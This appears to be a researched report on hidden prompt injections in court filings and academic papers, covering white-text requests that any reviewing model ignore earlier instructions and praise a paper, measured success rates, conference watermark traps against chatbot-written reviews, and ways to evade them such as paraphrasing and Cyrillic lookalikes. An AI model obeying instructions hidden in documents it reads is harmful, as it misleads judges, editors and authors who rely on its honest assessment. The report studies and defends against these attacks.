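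On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion in a Connecticut court. The motion contained a request, in white 3-point type, for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the case on paper and found the hidden text.

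The instruction had no effect on the case because the court does not use AI to review filings. The plaintiff called the instruction an audit of the court's systems. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a single informal trial in which its journalists uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

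Spader still imposed a sanction on 6 August. Connecticut had amended its court rules on AI in June, but the changes were meant to address invented citations, so he relied on the older duties of candour and good faith. He wrote that a filing's integrity rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

The case continues, but as a sanction the plaintiff must now file on paper. This also defends against hidden text, because white letters disappear when someone prints and scans a page, though the plaintiff pointed out that light grey letters might still appear in the scan.

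Ward believes this is the first confirmed attempt against an American court (*In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, 2026). He also describes a petition that two lawyers filed in a Brazilian labour court earlier in 2026, which contained white text instructing an AI system to contest it only superficially. That court also found the text before it could affect the outcome.

### What the counts miss

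The figure of eight pages per million comes from a search for known phrases, so it leaves out instructions in unfamiliar wording, most instructions in other languages, and any written inside pictures. It also leaves out false statements that contain no instruction, such as the council's hidden sentence about the price. The search would also miss any site that used cloaking to show its instructions only to AI agents.

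Common Crawl also lacks most of what people read after logging in. Google notes that it omits most social media, and it contains no private email or company documents. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text took over an unprotected email summariser every time. The test shows what can happen without defences, but not how many such emails people receive.

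Hidden instructions may be much more common in private files. Roughly 700 per million CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ contained them, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. The two studies used different detection methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But job applicants have good reason to expect that software will read their CVs, and they stand to gain if it follows their instructions, while most web page authors are not writing with such software in mind.

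The harm caused by hidden instructions is harder to count than the pages that contain them. A company can find a planted sentence by searching its files, but to find a victim it has to connect a wrong answer or an unexpected payment with a page that an agent read, perhaps weeks earlier. The page may have changed by then. Someone whose agent paid $3 for a useless licence might never notice, or would probably report a scam or a faulty assistant rather than a prompt injection.

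## Hidden instructions in academic peer review

In academic peer review, people have used hidden instructions both to cheat and to catch others cheating. A journal or conference sends each submitted paper to several researchers, who recommend whether to publish it. Some of them upload the paper to a chatbot and submit its answer as their own review, even where the rules forbid this. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI helped to write at least 15.8 per cent of the reviews for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An author who expects such a reviewer can hide an instruction in the PDF that tells the chatbot to praise the paper. The organisers can also hide an instruction to include a particular phrase, which will reveal the reviews that came from a chatbot.

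### Authors who asked for praise

In mid-2025, a Japanese reporter selected all the text of a preprint (a paper posted online, usually before peer review) and revealed a line of white text instructing any model to ignore its earlier instructions and write only a positive review. The news outlet Nikkei Asia found 17 such preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Nair (2026) in *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, a commentary that treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct, counts 18.

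One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. That defence is weak because a test needs only a recognisable phrase, and an order to praise the paper also benefits its author. ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

The practice has also reached published papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that a biomechanics journal had published a paper containing a hidden request for a positive review, and that the publisher had retracted it. It also describes a preprint with a request in one of its figures, written in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found the preprint by searching Google Scholar for typical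 injection phrases, then searched the PDF for the word "Ignore". The journal version did not contain the text.

### Whether the requests work

Authors caught hiding instructions in their papers in 2025 may have gained nothing. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati et al., 2025) tested one of that year's hidden requests on two papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times with the request and five times without it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The model listed weaknesses every time, although the request told it not to. Two papers are a small sample, and ratings that start at 8 or above have little room to rise. But the researchers later tested earlier prompts more extensively and found that they either had no effect or worked less well than prompts the researchers had written themselves.

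Those stronger prompts were meant to make the chatbot refuse to review the paper, mark its review so that the author could recognise it, or recommend acceptance. The chatbot can mark a review by replacing some letters in an ordinary phrase with Cyrillic lookalikes, so that a search for the usual spelling doesn't find the phrase.

Collu and colleagues added the prompts to 26 rejected ICLR papers. They based four different review requests on a survey of researchers, because an author cannot know what a reviewer will type. The prompts generally worked on GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on surrounding the hidden text with tags suited to the model. An author who did not know which model the reviewer would use could still succeed by hiding several prompts in the same file. Prompts with lookalike letters or split keywords still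 worked, and a search like Brown's would probably miss them.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran a larger test on the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini. They hid instructions in 100 computer science papers from before November 2022 and ran 5,600 trials. ChatGPT followed the instructions 78 per cent of the time and Gemini 86 per cent. Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, gives separate rates for four of the five requests:

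| Hidden request | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Write a harsh review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refuse to write a review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Include a phrase with lookalike letters | 90.3% | 88.8% |

The fifth request was to send the user to a website. Instructions at the beginning of a paper worked better than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini.

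An author would probably gain less than the first row suggests. Torrielli compares the tone of the altered reviews with that of human reviews, but chatbots may praise a paper without any hidden text, as GPT-4o did in the pilot by Collu and colleagues. The other rows are better evidence, because a chatbot would rarely refuse or use Cyrillic letters without being instructed to.

Rao and colleagues had a model rate the same papers with and without a hidden request for a rating of 9 or 10. The request raised the average rating from 7.0 to 8.24 for 50 random ICLR submissions and from 6.96 to 8.6 for 50 rejected ones. A short request can raise scores, though not always to the level it asks for. Even without hidden text, the model gave the rejected papers almost the same average rating as the random sample, so its ratings were of little use.

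*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* found larger effects in medicine, where hidden text changed the recommendation in 608 of 720 simulated reviews (84.4 per cent). The rate ranged from 57.2 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for DeepSeek. When the user's request included a warning about hidden text, the overall rate fell only to 76.8 per cent. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou (2025) refined a prompt by testing it repeatedly against a simulated reviewer, and often obtained full marks from leading models. A detector greatly reduced the success rate, but an attacker who adapted to it could partly evade it.

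Newer models seem to resist simple injections better. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (*This is an Excellent Paper*, 2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing hidden instructions. The instructions had a negligible effect on most of the leading models, but GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible, and long injections in longer papers affected Gemini 3 Pro. The trials tested grading with simple injections, so they don't show that the same models would resist a refined prompt like Zhou's.

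### How organisers detect copied reviews

Detectors of AI-written text have trouble telling a review that a chatbot wrote from one that it only polished. They also risk accusing the same innocent people repeatedly, because a reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot will do so in every review. Rao and colleagues avoid judging style altogether. Their method works as follows:

1. The organisers draw up a long list of possible phrases.
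2. They pick one at random for each paper and record it.
3. They add hidden text to the PDF, asking any model that reviews the paper to include that phrase.
4. When the review arrives, they search it for the phrase they picked.
5. A statistical test decides whether they can treat a match as evidence.

The phrase acts as a watermark, a mark that reveals where a text came from. A reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chatbot and copies the answer will probably submit the phrase with it. Someone who writes her own review normally doesn't see the phrase, so she could include it only by chance.

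The researchers tried three kinds of phrase on GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the range of results when the request was in white text at the end of the paper, and how often the phrase remained after a model paraphrased the review.

| Kind of phrase | Example | Possible phrases | Included by the model | Remained after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | "Following Kunz et al. (2018)" | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |
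| Opening words | "This article focuses on the key topic" | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| Rare technical term | "hidden confounding" | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |

The list of citations combined 9,999 common American surnames with 11 years. The technical terms were the 1,000 least common keywords among ICLR's 2024 submissions. Citations worked best, but they put a false statement into the review, which might confuse the paper's authors if a careless reviewer left it in.

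### The chance of a false accusation

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, all written by people, and uses the list of 109,989 citations. Some reviews will contain a listed citation by chance, because a reviewer may mention a real paper by somebody called Smith. Let nᵢ be the number of listed citations in review i, W the number of citations on the list and R the number of reviews. The organisers picked the citation for each paper without knowing what the review would contain. The chance that they picked one of the nᵢ is therefore nᵢ/W, however unusual the reviewer's style may be. The chance of at least one false accusation cannot exceed the sum of these chances:

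P(any false accusation) ≤ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_R) / W

Rao and colleagues counted the listed citations in 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found an average of 0.032 per review. At that rate, 10,000 reviews would contain about 320, and the bound is

320 / 109,989 ≈ 0.0029

or 0.29 per cent. If the conference repeated the whole exercise about 340 times, it should expect to accuse an innocent reviewer no more than once.

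The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to allow for many tests, would never let the organisers accuse anyone. It divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews, so an overall risk of 5 per cent would allow each of the 10,000 reviews a risk of at most 1 in 200,000. Even a review with one listed citation exceeds that limit, with a risk of 1 in 109,989. The method of Rao and colleagues wastes less of the permitted risk because reviews with no listed citations use none of it.

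With a shorter list, the sum can exceed the limit. The 1,200 opening phrases appeared about 120 times in the same reviews, which gives a bound of 10 per cent. The method then sets aside some reviews that contain listed phrases, and some phrases that appear in many reviews, until the sum is low enough. It does this before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. If it did so afterwards, the choice would depend on the random draw and the guarantee would fail.

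Setting reviews aside also means missing some reviewers who used a chatbot. The researchers mixed 100 watermarked chatbot reviews with the 2021 reviews. With citations as the watermark and a risk limit of 1 per cent, they detected all 100. At a limit of 5 per cent, they detected 44 with opening phrases but only 4 with technical terms, because an ordinary review contained between four and five of the listed terms. They accused no human reviewer in any of these tests.

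The bound covers only reviewers who write the phrase by chance. The test would also flag a reviewer who notices the hidden text and quotes it in a complaint, so someone has to read each flagged review before acting on it.

### ICML 2026

The machine-learning conference ICML used the method in 2026. Nihar Shah, one of the method's inventors, was the conference's scientific integrity chair. Researchers disagreed about the use of AI in reviewing, so the organisers set two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own reviews. The organisers assigned reviewers to Policy A only if they had chosen it or had said either was acceptable.

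*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers picked two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. Shortly before the submission deadline, they tested the instructions on leading models, most of which followed them more than 80 per cent of the time. The organisers then searched the Policy A reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, partly to exclude reviewers who had only mentioned the watermark.

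They found violations in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. They deleted those reviews. Many reviewers at ICML are also responsible for a submission of their own, and the organisers rejected 497 papers because the reviewer designated for the paper had broken the rule. This was about 2 per cent of submissions. The penalty also fell on any co-authors, whether or not they had done anything wrong. (*IntraGuard* (2026) gives the number of reviewers whose papers ICML rejected as 398, but the conference's own statement gives 506.)

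Two phrases make coincidence much less likely than one. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs. If a human review happens to contain 50 of the phrases, these form 1,225 pairs. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, judging by its figure of 1 per cent, so the chance of even one accidental match would be at most

80,000 × 1,225 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 per cent. The figure of 50 is only an assumption. If reviews contained 200 of the phrases on average, and about equally many each, the bound would rise to 11 per cent. Even then, the expected number of accidental matches would be about one tenth of a review, compared with 795 detections. Coincidence therefore cannot explain more than a tiny part of the total.

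A match is strong evidence that a model read the PDF and that some of its output reached the review, but it does not show how much work the reviewer did. *AI's latest casualty* argues that reviewers whose reviews were mostly AI-generated had probably handed over the thinking as well. The organisers found 51 people with violations in more than half of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. The inference is weaker for the other 455, and Agarwal and colleagues decline to judge the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions. These questions did not matter under Policy A, because any use of a model broke the rule.

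### NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS, a third large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but allows them to use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the instructions were to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper".

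Some reviewers found the text without using a chatbot to write anything. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews them, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found the instruction in one paper, he assumed its authors had planted it and recommended rejection. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading an online discussion. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the copy of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for reviewers.

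A reviewer who finds hidden text cannot easily tell who put it there. The organisers can compare the file they sent out with the one the author uploaded, but the reviewer has only the altered copy. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but Auer suspects that reviewers who did not report it may have rejected papers without realising that the organisers had added it.

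If every paper carried an instruction with the same phrases, as Atito's account suggests, the method would lack the random draw that limits false accusations, and a person could easily write "The claims of the paper". She may have meant that only the surrounding wording was the same. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective. Shah says he shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, but it is unclear how closely they followed it.

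### Trust, deception and accessibility

Auer mainly objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Shah replies that researchers gave ICML's approach "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving copied AI reviews. He led the effort, and The Transmitter gives no survey to support his impression. A better reply is that ICML's reviewers had agreed not to use models, and that authors also have to trust reviewers. A reviewer who breaks the rules by giving a paper to a chatbot harms its author, who usually can't find out.

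The organisers also deceive reviewers, at least in a limited sense, because they send out files containing text that they do not mention or show. Telling everyone that papers may contain hidden instructions would remove most of the deception while keeping the random phrases secret. It would also have helped Auer. More reviewers would then look for the text and remove it, but at ICML people knew about the watermark for almost the entire review period, and the organisers still detected 795 reviews.

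Atito thinks that hidden prompts may remove some bad reviews but leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved, and that people blame reviewers too readily because their failures are visible. ICML's figures do not show whether she is right. After deleting 795 reviews, the organisers had to find new reviewers for some papers, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that reviewers whose own papers were rejected may stop responding.

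Accessibility is a harder problem. A blind reviewer's screen reader may read the hidden instruction aloud, as it may with the hidden text in TrapDoc's altered assignments. She might think the author was cheating, or she might include the requested phrase in her review because the instruction seems to come from the conference. ICML's manual check should clear a reviewer who mentions the watermark, but it may not clear one who follows the instruction herself. The organisers could give screen-reader users a clean copy, but those reviewers would have to disclose a disability or ask for special treatment. Rao and colleagues did not include screen readers in their experiments.

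### How reviewers can avoid detection

Agarwal and colleagues say their method is easy to get around, because a reviewer can delete the hidden text or read and rewrite the chatbot's answer. Rao and colleagues tested three simpler attempts. In the first, they asked another model to paraphrase the review, which always removed the opening phrases but seldom removed the citations.

They also asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text that would make a review detectable. The model detected the request for a citation in 19 per cent of papers, for a technical term in 9 per cent and for an opening phrase in 3 per cent. In some cases it reported the hidden text but still followed it when asked for a review. A newer model might detect the text more often.

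Removing a paper's last page would defend against instructions hidden there. When the researchers moved the hidden text to an earlier page, GPT-4o included an invented citation in only 46 per cent of reviews and an opening phrase in 21 per cent. These tests also used different combinations of phrase and hiding method, so position may not explain all of the drop from the earlier rates.

*IntraGuard* also criticizes existing methods for using similar hidden text in every file and placing it in parts of the PDF that are easy to clean. It proposes making better use of the file's structure. This might defeat a simple cleaning program, but it would not stop a reviewer from photographing the page or rewriting the model's answer.

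Detection therefore works mainly on reviewers who copy a chatbot's answer without much thought. Catching them is useful, since they are probably the least likely to have read the paper. But the number detected is a poor estimate of how many reviewers broke the rule, because the most careful rule-breakers escape detection.

### Watermarks made of style or facts

A reviewer who notices a single phrase can easily delete it, so later methods spread the signal through the whole review. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on in-context watermarks, in which an instruction in the model's input creates a pattern in its output. The pattern can consist of unusual Unicode characters, words that begin with certain letters, words from a chosen list, or acrostics. The organisers need no access to the model, but rewriting the text can damage the pattern, and following it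 may make the writing awkward.

SemTrace uses pairs of true facts from the paper that an ordinary review would probably not mention. For example, one pair might be that a model was trained on 40,000 images and that one experiment took six hours. The program makes 12 such pairs and assigns the paper a code of six zeros and six ones, in which each digit selects one fact from a pair. The chatbot receives a hidden instruction to mention the 12 selected facts without changing its judgement of the paper.

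A second model later checks which fact from each pair the review supports. It leaves the position blank if it finds neither fact or clear support for both. If at least eight positions are filled, the review's score is the number of filled positions that match the code minus the number that do not. For example, a review with ten matches and one mismatch would score 9.

The researchers tested this on papers from ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024. They set the threshold just high enough to avoid flagging any reviews of unmarked papers. They then had a model paraphrase the marked reviews. In one version, they first warned the model that the text might contain a watermark.

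| Marked reviews detected | ICML papers | ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98% |
| Paraphrased | 68% | 92% |
| Paraphrased with a warning | 98% | 94% |

Oddly, the warned model did less damage, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show resistance to an attacker who knows how the method works. The percentages are all multiples of two, which would fit a sample of only 50 reviews per conference.

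SemTrace avoids inventing citations but loses the older method's strongest feature, the random choice from 109,989 citations. A code with six zeros and six ones has only 924 possible forms, so choosing one at random protects much less against coincidence. The protection comes mainly from the rarity of the facts. Reviews of unmarked papers filled only 1.3 to 1.5 of the 12 positions on average, far below the required eight. But the same language model wrote the reviews of both marked and unmarked papers, in a fixed format. A human expert might mention details that the model usually leaves out, and the test included no human reviews. A conference would need to run SemTrace on thousands of human reviews before using it to accuse anyone.

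### If models stopped obeying hidden text

All these watermarks depend on the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. Torrielli concludes that attack and detection are symmetrical, because anyone who can make a model add a watermark can make it do anything else. If chatbots treated the whole PDF as data and never followed instructions in it, hidden requests for praise would fail, but so would the organisers' requests for a phrase or a selection of facts. Reviews copied from a chatbot would then have no watermark to identify them.

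The symmetry is only approximate for current models. In Torrielli's tests, ChatGPT added the watermark far more often than it wrote a harsh review. ICML found in early 2026 that most leading models would add a harmless phrase, while Wanjura and colleagues found that most would not change a grade. A model may have learned to reject requests that look like cheating without learning to ignore hidden instructions in general. Organisers could keep using that difference for a while, but dishonest authors could look for requests that seem harmless and still improve a review.

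Defences outside the model would also affect both uses. A chatbot that removed hidden text before reading the paper would remove both the author's request and the organisers', and one that reported the text would warn the reviewer. The chatbot cannot make an exception for organisers unless it can reliably recognise them, and the company running it might reasonably refuse to help a third party monitor its users.

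Organisers could replace the hidden instruction with a false detail, such as a dataset that the paper never used, and check whether the review mentions it. A model that ignored every command might still repeat the detail, as models did with the hidden false text in TrapDoc. But the review would then judge the paper partly on something its authors never wrote, and a chatbot that read only the visible page would miss the detail, just as it would miss a hidden instruction.
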